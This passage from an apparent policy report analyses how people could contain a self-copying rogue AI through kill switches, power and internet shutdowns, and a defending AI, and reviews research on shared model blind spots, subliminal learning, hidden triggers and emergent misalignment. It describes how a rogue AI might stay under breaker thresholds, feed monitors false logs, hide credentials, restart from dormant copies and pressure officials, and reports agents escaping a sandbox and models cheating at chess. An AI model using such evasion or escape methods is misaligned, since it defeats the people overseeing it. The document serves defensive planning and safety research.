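Under this scheme, people should move up a class when the damage from the AI exceeds roughly what the stronger shutdown would cause. That protects the public from overreaction, but it is a poor rule for an AI that copies itself. A limited shutdown could still work just after an escape, when the damage is small, but the copies may be everywhere by the time the damage is large. A rule based on expected damage would allow people to act sooner. Gruetzemacher also thinks that few incidents would require closing just two or three data centres, because an AI that had spread beyond one would probably have spread much further. Officials might therefore have to jump from a local measure to a very disruptive one.

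### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings pass a safety limit. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. The breaker separates the systems automatically, and people investigate before reconnecting them. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

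A rogue AI would adapt to whatever people did, so it calls for deliberate escalation rather than automatic breakers. Officials would choose each step, with more senior people authorising the harsher ones, and would keep it in force until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. An automatic breaker is risky because an AI that learned its threshold could stay just below it, or cross it on purpose to make people shut down something they needed. Gruetzemacher would still consider breakers with extreme thresholds in case the AI had already crippled people's ability to respond.

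Escalation is slow, and OpenAI has tried to speed it up since the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, when an AI monitor reports that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. Pausing by default matters because in June its on-call staff received an alarm about the same tests and let them continue.

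Cutting off a rogue AI, however, depends on detecting what it is doing. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to spot. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks, and it caught only eight in all ten runs. People may need an AI to tell them when to cut off power, chips or networks, so this approach doesn't avoid AI altogether.

### Off switches in 2026

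Politicians took up the idea after the summer's break-ins. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to draft AI safety rules and revived the kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The British government rejected calls for a switch because it would not stop systems built in the United States (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

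In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article in Scientific American, Vermeer calls a local cut-off "technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable, and thinks local measures could have dealt with the incidents so far. A worldwide cut-off would be almost impossible. The software company MuleSoft already sells a switch that blocks the credentials an agent is using, for one request or for a customer's whole account. This helps only against agents that need those credentials, and a rogue AI might have others that nobody knows about.

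Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building the control into the chips. A stop signal has to reach every chip, and a rogue AI could block it. Nitzberg would instead have each chip stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Blocking the message would then shut the AI down, even on machines nobody had found. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a related proposal in 2024 for chips that need a valid licence to run.

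Chips that stop working without a signal from the authorities are the most promising design for use against an AI that has spread, because people would not have to locate its copies. But a rogue AI could still use chips made without this control, so the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require it. Engineers would also have to make the control hard to tamper with. And if the signal failed by accident, every hospital and business relying on those chips would lose the use of them.

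*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible switches at many levels, from one chip to a whole network. Different organisations control them, so responders would need to know where the AI was running, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call. If an agent had escaped without its developer noticing, responders might need to use several broad switches at once. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls talk of a single switch reductive, given how many technologies are connected.

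Other critics worry about who would use the switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have not settled who would pull it, what it would shut off or what would justify using it. Vermeer points out that a company loses money and falls behind its competitors during a shutdown, so it might not use even a simple switch. A shutdown would also hurt the company's customers. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for one because it could disrupt daily work around the world.

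### Cutting the power to a data centre

Governments could try to cut the electricity if a company would not or could not act. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American officials could not do this both quickly and lawfully. They consider an AI that runs on identifiable hardware and is only moderately dangerous, since officials facing the end of civilisation might ignore the law.

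In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, modifies it for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The model's developer has no control over the modified version. The agent has created credentials that nobody has listed, and it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

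The data centre's operator could switch the agent off, but might be unwilling or impossible to reach. A court order would take time, and the AI might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the laws governing the grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away.

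Congress could change the law to allow a faster order to cut power, but the machines might still keep running. Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running when they were cut off from the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their generators so that homes could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). To shut a data centre down, someone would also have to enter the building and stop the generators.

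Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a rogue AI could use many smaller sites that officials know little about. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can move faster than people can find it and issue an order. A switch has no goals, but trust is still a problem because the people who control it can be deceived, bribed or threatened. A capable AI would try to make the developer, the operator and the officials all fail to act at the same time.

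### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet to fight an AI that has already spread. The easiest target is the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many networks keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A rogue AI could store the numbers it needed and carry on, while most people would lose access to websites and online services.

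The system that routes traffic between networks is another target. If the largest network providers all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

The third method is to disconnect the cables. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time, but thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain.

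A partial network shutdown would hinder the AI from spreading copies of itself much more than it would hinder existing copies from cooperating. Suppose the AI's weights take up 400 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 53 minutes over a link that carries a billion bits a second, but 37 days over one that carries a million. A 10-kilobyte message with new orders would still take less than a tenth of a second on the slow link. Delaying the spread would also require closing faster routes, since a satellite link carrying 100 million bits a second could send the weights in about nine hours.

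Shutting down the internet would do serious harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of factories and utilities all use it. Gruetzemacher warns that an outage lasting days could cause a supply chain collapse unlike any in history.

### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. This produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. A metal building without windows would cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength, so computers inside a data centre might survive.

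One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive a pulse above three-quarters of its peak strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take roughly 150 explosions. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

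Power lines are more vulnerable than well-shielded computers because long wires collect more of the pulse. People could lose electricity, communications, and the equipment they needed to fight back, while a rogue AI kept running in protected buildings with generators. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer doubts this option is viable, and suggests instead cutting power to the AI's region if people know where it is.

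### Why a contained AI can return

Cutting power would leave a rogue AI's weights on disk, and software that starts automatically could run the model again when the power returned. Gruetzemacher expects this to happen by default as people relax containment, even if the AI had made no plans to survive. Any dormant copies it had hidden on consumer devices could restart too.

Lifting the restrictions in stages would help. People could disable the networks before restoring power, so that any copy that started running again could not contact the others, then check each machine before reconnecting it. But the checks would have to be very good. If 10,000 machines held copies and the checks caught 99.9% of them, ten copies would remain. One could be enough to restart the spread if nobody had fixed the flaws it used to spread before.

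### How containment could buy time for a defending AI

Containment could, however, give people time to test a defending AI before relying on it. An uncontained rogue AI would put them under pressure to release whatever defender they had within hours. If they had cut off its fastest connections, and each new copy of the rogue AI took weeks to send, they could spend days looking for faults in the defender and perhaps reject it. The extra time would improve their decision only if they had useful tests to run.

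Containment could also reduce the skill and freedom the defender needed. If the machines were disconnected, a technician could bring a checking tool on a disk and run it with the owner's permission, so the tool would not have to break in. It would face one isolated copy at a time, so a bounded system that would lose to the whole group could be enough. People would still need something stronger for copies running on machines whose owners refused to help.

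Vermeer's plan to use AI tools before restricting the internet might spare people the disruption of a shutdown if the tools worked. Trying vetted tools first makes sense, but deploying an untested one first would waste the time that containment could provide. Gruetzemacher's framework classifies such tools inconsistently. It lists deploying a countermeasure AI in Class 0, the mildest class, alongside closer monitoring and isolating single systems, but a footnote puts Vermeer's AI tools in Class 1. The two entries would be compatible if the Class 0 system stayed inside one facility, but Gruetzemacher does not say that it would, and a system that spreads itself does not belong in Class 0.

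Gaining time through a shutdown would cause serious harm, and the broad shutdowns needed in the worst emergencies could be sustained for the least time. A country could probably endure the closure of some cloud regions for weeks, but a national blackout would endanger hospital patients almost immediately. Stocks of food and medicine would let people hold out longer. Gruetzemacher argues that they would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, and might deter an AI that was estimating its chances of success.

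Testing a defender also requires some of the equipment that containment would switch off. Before any emergency, governments would have to choose a few data centres to keep running, cut them off from outside networks and make sure no rogue copy was inside. Backup generators, which make a hostile site hard to shut down, would let testing continue at these sites after grid power was cut.

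## Evidence on how much capability defence needs

Nobody has observed a defending AI fight a rogue one, so there is no direct evidence of how capable the defender would need to be. But researchers have measured parts of the work, and they know roughly how well AI systems find and repair software flaws, how long repairs take to reach computers, and how criminals who use AI get into networks.

### The balance between offence and defence

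The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Researchers often express it as a ratio of spending. If an invader has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. People who defend computers may have no such advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars have argued for decades about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace, and that they seem to lean towards attackers.

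There may be no single answer to how much capability defence needs. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define a balance only for a particular goal, kind of conflict and set of opponents. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, calls the idea of a single balance the most important misconception about the subject. A rogue AI that can use any computer has an easier task than one that must break into a particular power station.

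Garfinkel and Dafoe's main point is that the balance between offence and defence can shift when both sides invest more, even if neither gains on the other. A wall along half a country's border is nearly useless because attackers can walk around it, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as effective. Similarly, extra resources help an attacker exploit gaps in a defence until the defender has enough to cover them all.

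They apply the same idea to zero days, software flaws that the defenders don't know about. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D) / N, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D) / N usable flaws.

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 it can use. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated discovery would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

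In this model, a defender can remove most of the danger without equalling its attacker. If the attacker finds all 100 flaws and the defender finds 90, only 10 are left to exploit. But an attacker may need only one. If the attacker finds 99, the defender must also find 99 to bring the expected number of usable flaws below one.

The model also treats all flaws as equally easy to find. If 20 of the 100 are so subtle that only the attacker's model can recognise them, the defenders could never find more than 80 with their weaker model, however large their advantage in computing power.

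### Automated repair in DARPA's competition

The best controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Organisers prohibited any human interaction with the systems, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and repairing it correctly. Speed and accuracy also counted.

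For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software. The competing systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, and each successful task cost about $152.

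These are combined totals for all seven teams, so they overstate what any one system could do. Planted flaws may also differ from the ones programmers make by accident. The systems found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that they wrote repairs for 11 of them, all in the programming language Java. They repaired none of the six they found in C, a language used in a lot of older and more basic software.

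Even so, the result is good evidence that writing repairs doesn't require a system as strong as the imagined rogue AI. The teams combined ordinary testing software with commercial models from 2025, which developers have since far surpassed. But the competition had no opponent trying to exploit the flaws while the systems worked, or to mislead the systems.

### Early access for defenders, and the repair backlog

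In 2026 AI companies tried to give defenders a head start. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. It later added about 150 more organisations, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, in over 15 countries. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme for security teams into three levels of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

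The models found flaws quickly. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that before Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had repaired in all of 2025. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that progress was now limited by how fast people could check, report and repair them.

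Later figures support this. The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the current version of the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Both sets cover only open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to software projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
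| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws still without a repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled. The number of possible flaws was even larger, at 37,966, of which outside security firms had checked 6,376.

The security company VulnCheck considers the record worse. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since September, based on entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list. Anthropic's figure of 629 is the better measure of progress because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains, it also includes repairs that projects released without replying to Anthropic's report. It still leaves out any repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made in their own products, which outsiders can't see.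 VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so both have an interest in how the project looks.

Some of the reports were also wrong, and the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software have to read each one. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no security flaw. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real applies only to findings that the outside firms had checked. Anthropic sent thousands of others to projects unchecked, often because the projects had asked for everything.

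KIberblick runs a much smaller search. It checks each flaw before reporting it and includes a proof that the project can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have repaired 80% of them. KIberblick attributes the difference in repair rates to this checking rather than to the choice of model. The sample is small and self-reported, but the result fits Anthropic's view that human review is the bottleneck.

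The optimistic part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, so a slow repair rate undermines it. Suppose each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, but the defenders repair only 12% of those they find, the share in Anthropic's November figures. The attacker then has about 80 usable flaws, compared with 9 if the defenders had repaired all they found. A stronger defending AI would find more flaws, but these would join the same repair queue.

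Some evidence also suggests that different searchers now find the same flaws. About 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's list are duplicates, up from two in September. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own findings, but others are flaws that somebody else had already reported. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that such overlap favours the defender, because a flaw the attacker finds is more likely to be one the defender has already repaired. Until the defender repairs a flaw, however, overlap means that an attacker with a similar model probably knows about it too.

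The strongest model may not be essential for finding flaws either. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (June 2026) called it simply untrue that Mythos is better at this than other models, though the brief post does not set out a comparison. But disclosures have increased well beyond Glasswing. Epoch AI found a spike in 2026 in the severe flaws that 21 major software organisations disclosed, and considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains part of it.

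### From a written repair to a protected machine

A repair protects nobody until people install it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that organisations take a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are known to be using. Competitors in DARPA's contest wrote a repair in 45 minutes on average. Even an AI that wrote repairs instantly would hardly shorten the 87 days, because most of the delay comes afterwards, while people test the repair and find a time when a hospital or factory can restart its machines.

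Attackers are much faster. The security company Rapid7 found that they began using serious flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). In 71% of the cases Rapid7 tracked, attacks began within a week of the flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

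Older flaws are dangerous too. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws from the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The median time between publication and confirmed use was 272 days, and only about 23% of the flaws had a confirmed use within the first week. Rapid7's figure probably differs because it covers recent activity, while the government's catalogue covers many years and may list a flaw long after the first attack. Both figures imply that a large share of attacks use flaws for which a repair exists or soon will.

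Publishing a fix can help attackers. Developers often fix a flaw in the main copy of their code but forget to add the fix to versions that customers already use. Anyone can read the published fix, learn what was wrong and attack the older versions. According to Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. A rogue AI could look for them with little effort, and so could a defender of modest ability.

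*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found in Microsoft's data that real attacks use a small subset of known flaws, so defenders can at least concentrate on those. VulnCheck has seen attackers use only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about human criminals, who have little reason to learn a new method while old ones work, but a rogue AI shut out of the easy routes would have more reason to try the other 440.

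### What AI-assisted attacks have looked like

The attacks of 2026 suggest that ordinary precautions still work. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

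This is the strongest evidence that defenders can succeed against stronger attackers. Good practice includes installing security updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting what each account can reach. None of these measures requires a powerful AI, and they would also slow the spread of a rogue AI's copies.

But the centre could judge only attacks that somebody had noticed, so its sample leaves out attackers skilled enough to stay hidden. AI played a part in just 8% of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter, so there is still little evidence. The people behind these attacks also used cheap models to make money, whereas a rogue AI might be a leading model that studies each defence that stopped it and keeps trying.

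Good practice is also hard to apply everywhere. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 machines and each has a 99% chance of being fully up to date. If the chances are independent, the probability that all of them are up to date is about 0.004%, so an attacker that can search every machine will almost certainly find a gap.

One gap rarely gives an attacker everything it wants, though. It usually has to look around, steal credentials and move to other machines, which can give the defender the advantage, because noticing any one of those steps is enough. If an intrusion takes ten steps and a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one step in 89% of intrusions. An opponent more careful than the July agents would take fewer steps and disguise them, and a disguise that fooled the monitor once would probably fool it every time.

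### The argument that defenders must teach AI to hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders can't rely on restricted tools. Security has long depended on the shortage of skilled attackers, for whom it was not worth designing a separate attack for every small target. AI agents remove that protection because they can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if nearly every attempt fails. Safeguards on commercial models don't help, because attackers can run open-weight models and remove the safeguards.

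Zhuo and colleagues think defenders can't predict how an attacker would exploit a flaw if their tools only look for flaws. They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, agents that learn to hack through training instead of following fixed procedures, and rules that confine those agents to closed practice networks under audit. Developers would then use what these agents learn to train separate agents that can only defend.

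Defenders have good reason to want an agent that can carry out attacks, because it would show which flaws to repair first. They already have more suspected flaws than they can repair, and AI models exaggerate how serious the flaws are. According to figures that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of one set of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

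Zhuo and colleagues wrote before the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents escaped from the kind of practice environment that they recommend. The break-in doesn't refute their proposal, because OpenAI's isolation was weak and a better-built environment might hold. But it shows that training a hacking agent carries a risk to weigh against the benefit, and both grow as the agent gets stronger. Their argument also concerns criminals who want money from many victims. A rogue AI looking for computers to run on would gain less from easy targets, because few of them have the chips that a leading model needs.

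The proposal also keeps the dangerous agent, an AI as skilled as the attacker, away from live networks. That agent would work in advance on copies of software, and a more limited AI would use the results. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for national security as a whole. It recommends that American government laboratories use AI on a large scale to search for new threats, because no theory can predict what 100,000 agents might discover. An attacker can tolerate failing almost every time if it can easily check whether an idea works.

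### Where defence looks hardest

A rogue AI might also attack outside software. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an online analysis of whether aligned AI could stop hostile AI, rates biology as strongly favouring offence and computer security as moderately favouring it. It rates the effect of mass propaganda as unclear and the balance in physical defence as dependent on circumstances. These ratings are speculative, as the analysis acknowledges.

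The rating for biology is nevertheless the easiest to justify. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy and can reach a connected machine in minutes. A vaccine has to be designed, tested for safety, manufactured and then given to each person. AI might greatly shorten the design stage without speeding up the others much. Transmissible vaccines, which would spread from person to person like the disease, might be faster, but according to the analysis it is doubtful that people or the law would accept them.

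Physical weapons raise a similar problem. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and that the first of a new class of submarine, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031. If AI speeds up the discovery of new weapons, defences that take that long to build could be out of date by the time they are finished.

The analysis also includes a "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, then the attacker succeeds however strong the defences are in every other domain. This follows directly from the assumptions, so the uncertainty is whether winning any single domain is enough to take over. A deadly engineered disease is the most plausible candidate. Against that threat, a stronger defending AI may be less useful than simpler measures, such as checking synthetic DNA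 orders before filling them, which the analysis lists among the precautions that need no AI.

### Which jobs need a comparably capable AI

Installing repairs, replacing stolen passwords and disconnecting machines do not need a highly capable AI. The delay in these jobs comes from people, permissions and equipment, and a cleverer AI would wait for the same approvals. Writing a repair for a known flaw probably doesn't need one either, since the 2025 systems successfully repaired most of the planted flaws they found, and people can test the result. The record on real flaws in C suggests there will be exceptions.

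Weaker models can find many unknown software flaws, but a rogue AI could still use any that only a model of its own ability could recognise. Defenders therefore gain from having a model close to the rogue AI's level. They can use it months before any emergency, on copies of software that aren't connected to live machines, so they don't have to give it the freedom that makes a hunter/killer AI dangerous. The gain depends on clearing the repair backlog first.

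Monitoring takes more skill as the opponent gets better at hiding. A modest model can sort the alerts that a careless intruder triggers, but spotting a well-disguised intruder may take a model with a similar level of understanding to the intruder's. Even then, the monitor does not need permission to change anything on the network.

Hunting an adaptive opponent across machines it already controls is the job most likely to need comparable capability in every respect, but it is also the job with the weakest evidence. DARPA's systems faced no opponent, Glasswing's partners searched their own software, and the criminals Britain's security centre observed mostly used known methods. The case for comparable capability rests on the argument that a weaker hunter would be outwitted, which nobody has yet tested against an AI that was trying to survive.

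## Whether the defending AI would share the rogue AI's defects

A defending AI trained in much the same way as the rogue AI might share its defects. It could misbehave for the same reason, or it could have the same blind spots and overlook what the rogue AI was doing. Researchers have good evidence that models share blind spots, but the evidence that they share a tendency to misbehave is newer and more disputed.

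### Why two models might fail alike

Two copies of one model have the same weights, so they share any defect in those weights. Models from different companies have separate weights, but their developers train them on much of the same public text. If that text contains a common mistake, or many stories about machines that resist being switched off, every company's model learns from it.

Developers also use similar training methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for results like passing a test. If the test has a loophole, the model can also earn the reward by cheating. Companies that reward their models in similar ways can therefore end up with models that are similarly inclined to cheat, even if they copy nothing from each other.

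One model can also help to train another. Machine-written training examples are cheaper than human ones, so developers often have a "teacher" model write text and then train a "student" model to imitate it. They also use models to score a student's answers. In both cases, the student can pick up the other model's faults along with its skills.

### Shared blind spots

Researchers usually measure shared blind spots with multiple-choice tests. Two models that both get a four-option question wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 such questions and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time,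 compared with about 13% expected by chance.

Choosing a defender from another company would remove only a little of this overlap. In the larger set, a typical pair of models from different companies and with different basic designs agreed about 40% of the time. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a design added about 8. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two.

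The overlap also grows with ability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models, counting only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. A defender as capable as the rogue AI would be in the range where the overlap is greatest.

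Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that was more accurate. Similarly, an AI monitor might find nothing odd in a rogue AI's plan because it would have reasoned the same way.

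Polling several models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

That last figure is more useful for security than for an exam. Security teams can investigate whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, whereas an exam requires one answer and nobody can tell which model has the right one. But teams that do this have more false alarms to check. In the hospital example, one monitor raised 100 false alarms a day, so 15 monitors whose false alarms never coincided would raise 1,500 a day, which would take a person 250 hours to check.

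A weaker model may also be worth including if it makes different mistakes. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers written by weaker ones, the strong models improved more if the two had made different mistakes before training. The experiment was about training, not monitoring, but it suggests that how much a second checker differs from the first can matter as much as its skill.

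All these results come from tests of knowledge and reasoning, and nobody has run the same comparison on models watching for an intruder. Mistakes in the answer keys could also exaggerate the overlap in errors among the best models, though they are unlikely to account for all of it. When a key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the test will mark them all wrong.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

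A model can also inherit a preference or habit from another model, even through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that hinted at owls and trained a student model on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

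van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other traits. Each student learned from 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences, and a control student learned from numbers written by a teacher without the preference. In the most striking case, the student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, against 0.06% for the control. A statistical test on one set of sequences could hardly tell them from the control's, so a developer who inspected such data would probably find nothing wrong.

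A harmful trait such as cheating can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless one such as a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat at chess against a program it could not beat honestly, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. Students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Students trained on numbers from unaltered teachers, or from teachers altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3%.

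The same team also transferred a hidden trigger from one model to another. The teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's. A defending AI might therefore acquire a fault that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test.

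The effect seems to require that teacher and student come from the same base model, the common starting point from which developers make specialised versions. In Cloud's experiments, the preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A likely explanation is that a change to the teacher's weights slightly alters everything it writes, and a student that starts from the same weights moves towards the same change when it learns to imitate that writing. The alterations would not have this effect on a different network. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's scores alone could carry a trait to a student, but they detected no transfer when the judge came from a different base model.

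The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a way of adapting a model with less compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The chess result doesn't fully rule this out, because those students were also trained with LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones from its training, but in only 13% when there were none. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models.

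The criticism is only partly reassuring for a defending AI, because a team that needed to adapt a model quickly would have good reason to choose LoRA, which takes less computing power. The safest course is to start from a different base model and not to use models from the rogue AI's family as teacher or judge. This would not stop faults that are visible in the training data, because a student trained on transcripts in which an agent cheats can learn to cheat whatever base model it started from.

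### What training an AI to attack might do to it

A defender could also acquire a defect from the training that prepared it for the job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model further training, called fine-tuning, on about 6,000 programming tasks. The example answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for and that the answers did not mention. Afterwards the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

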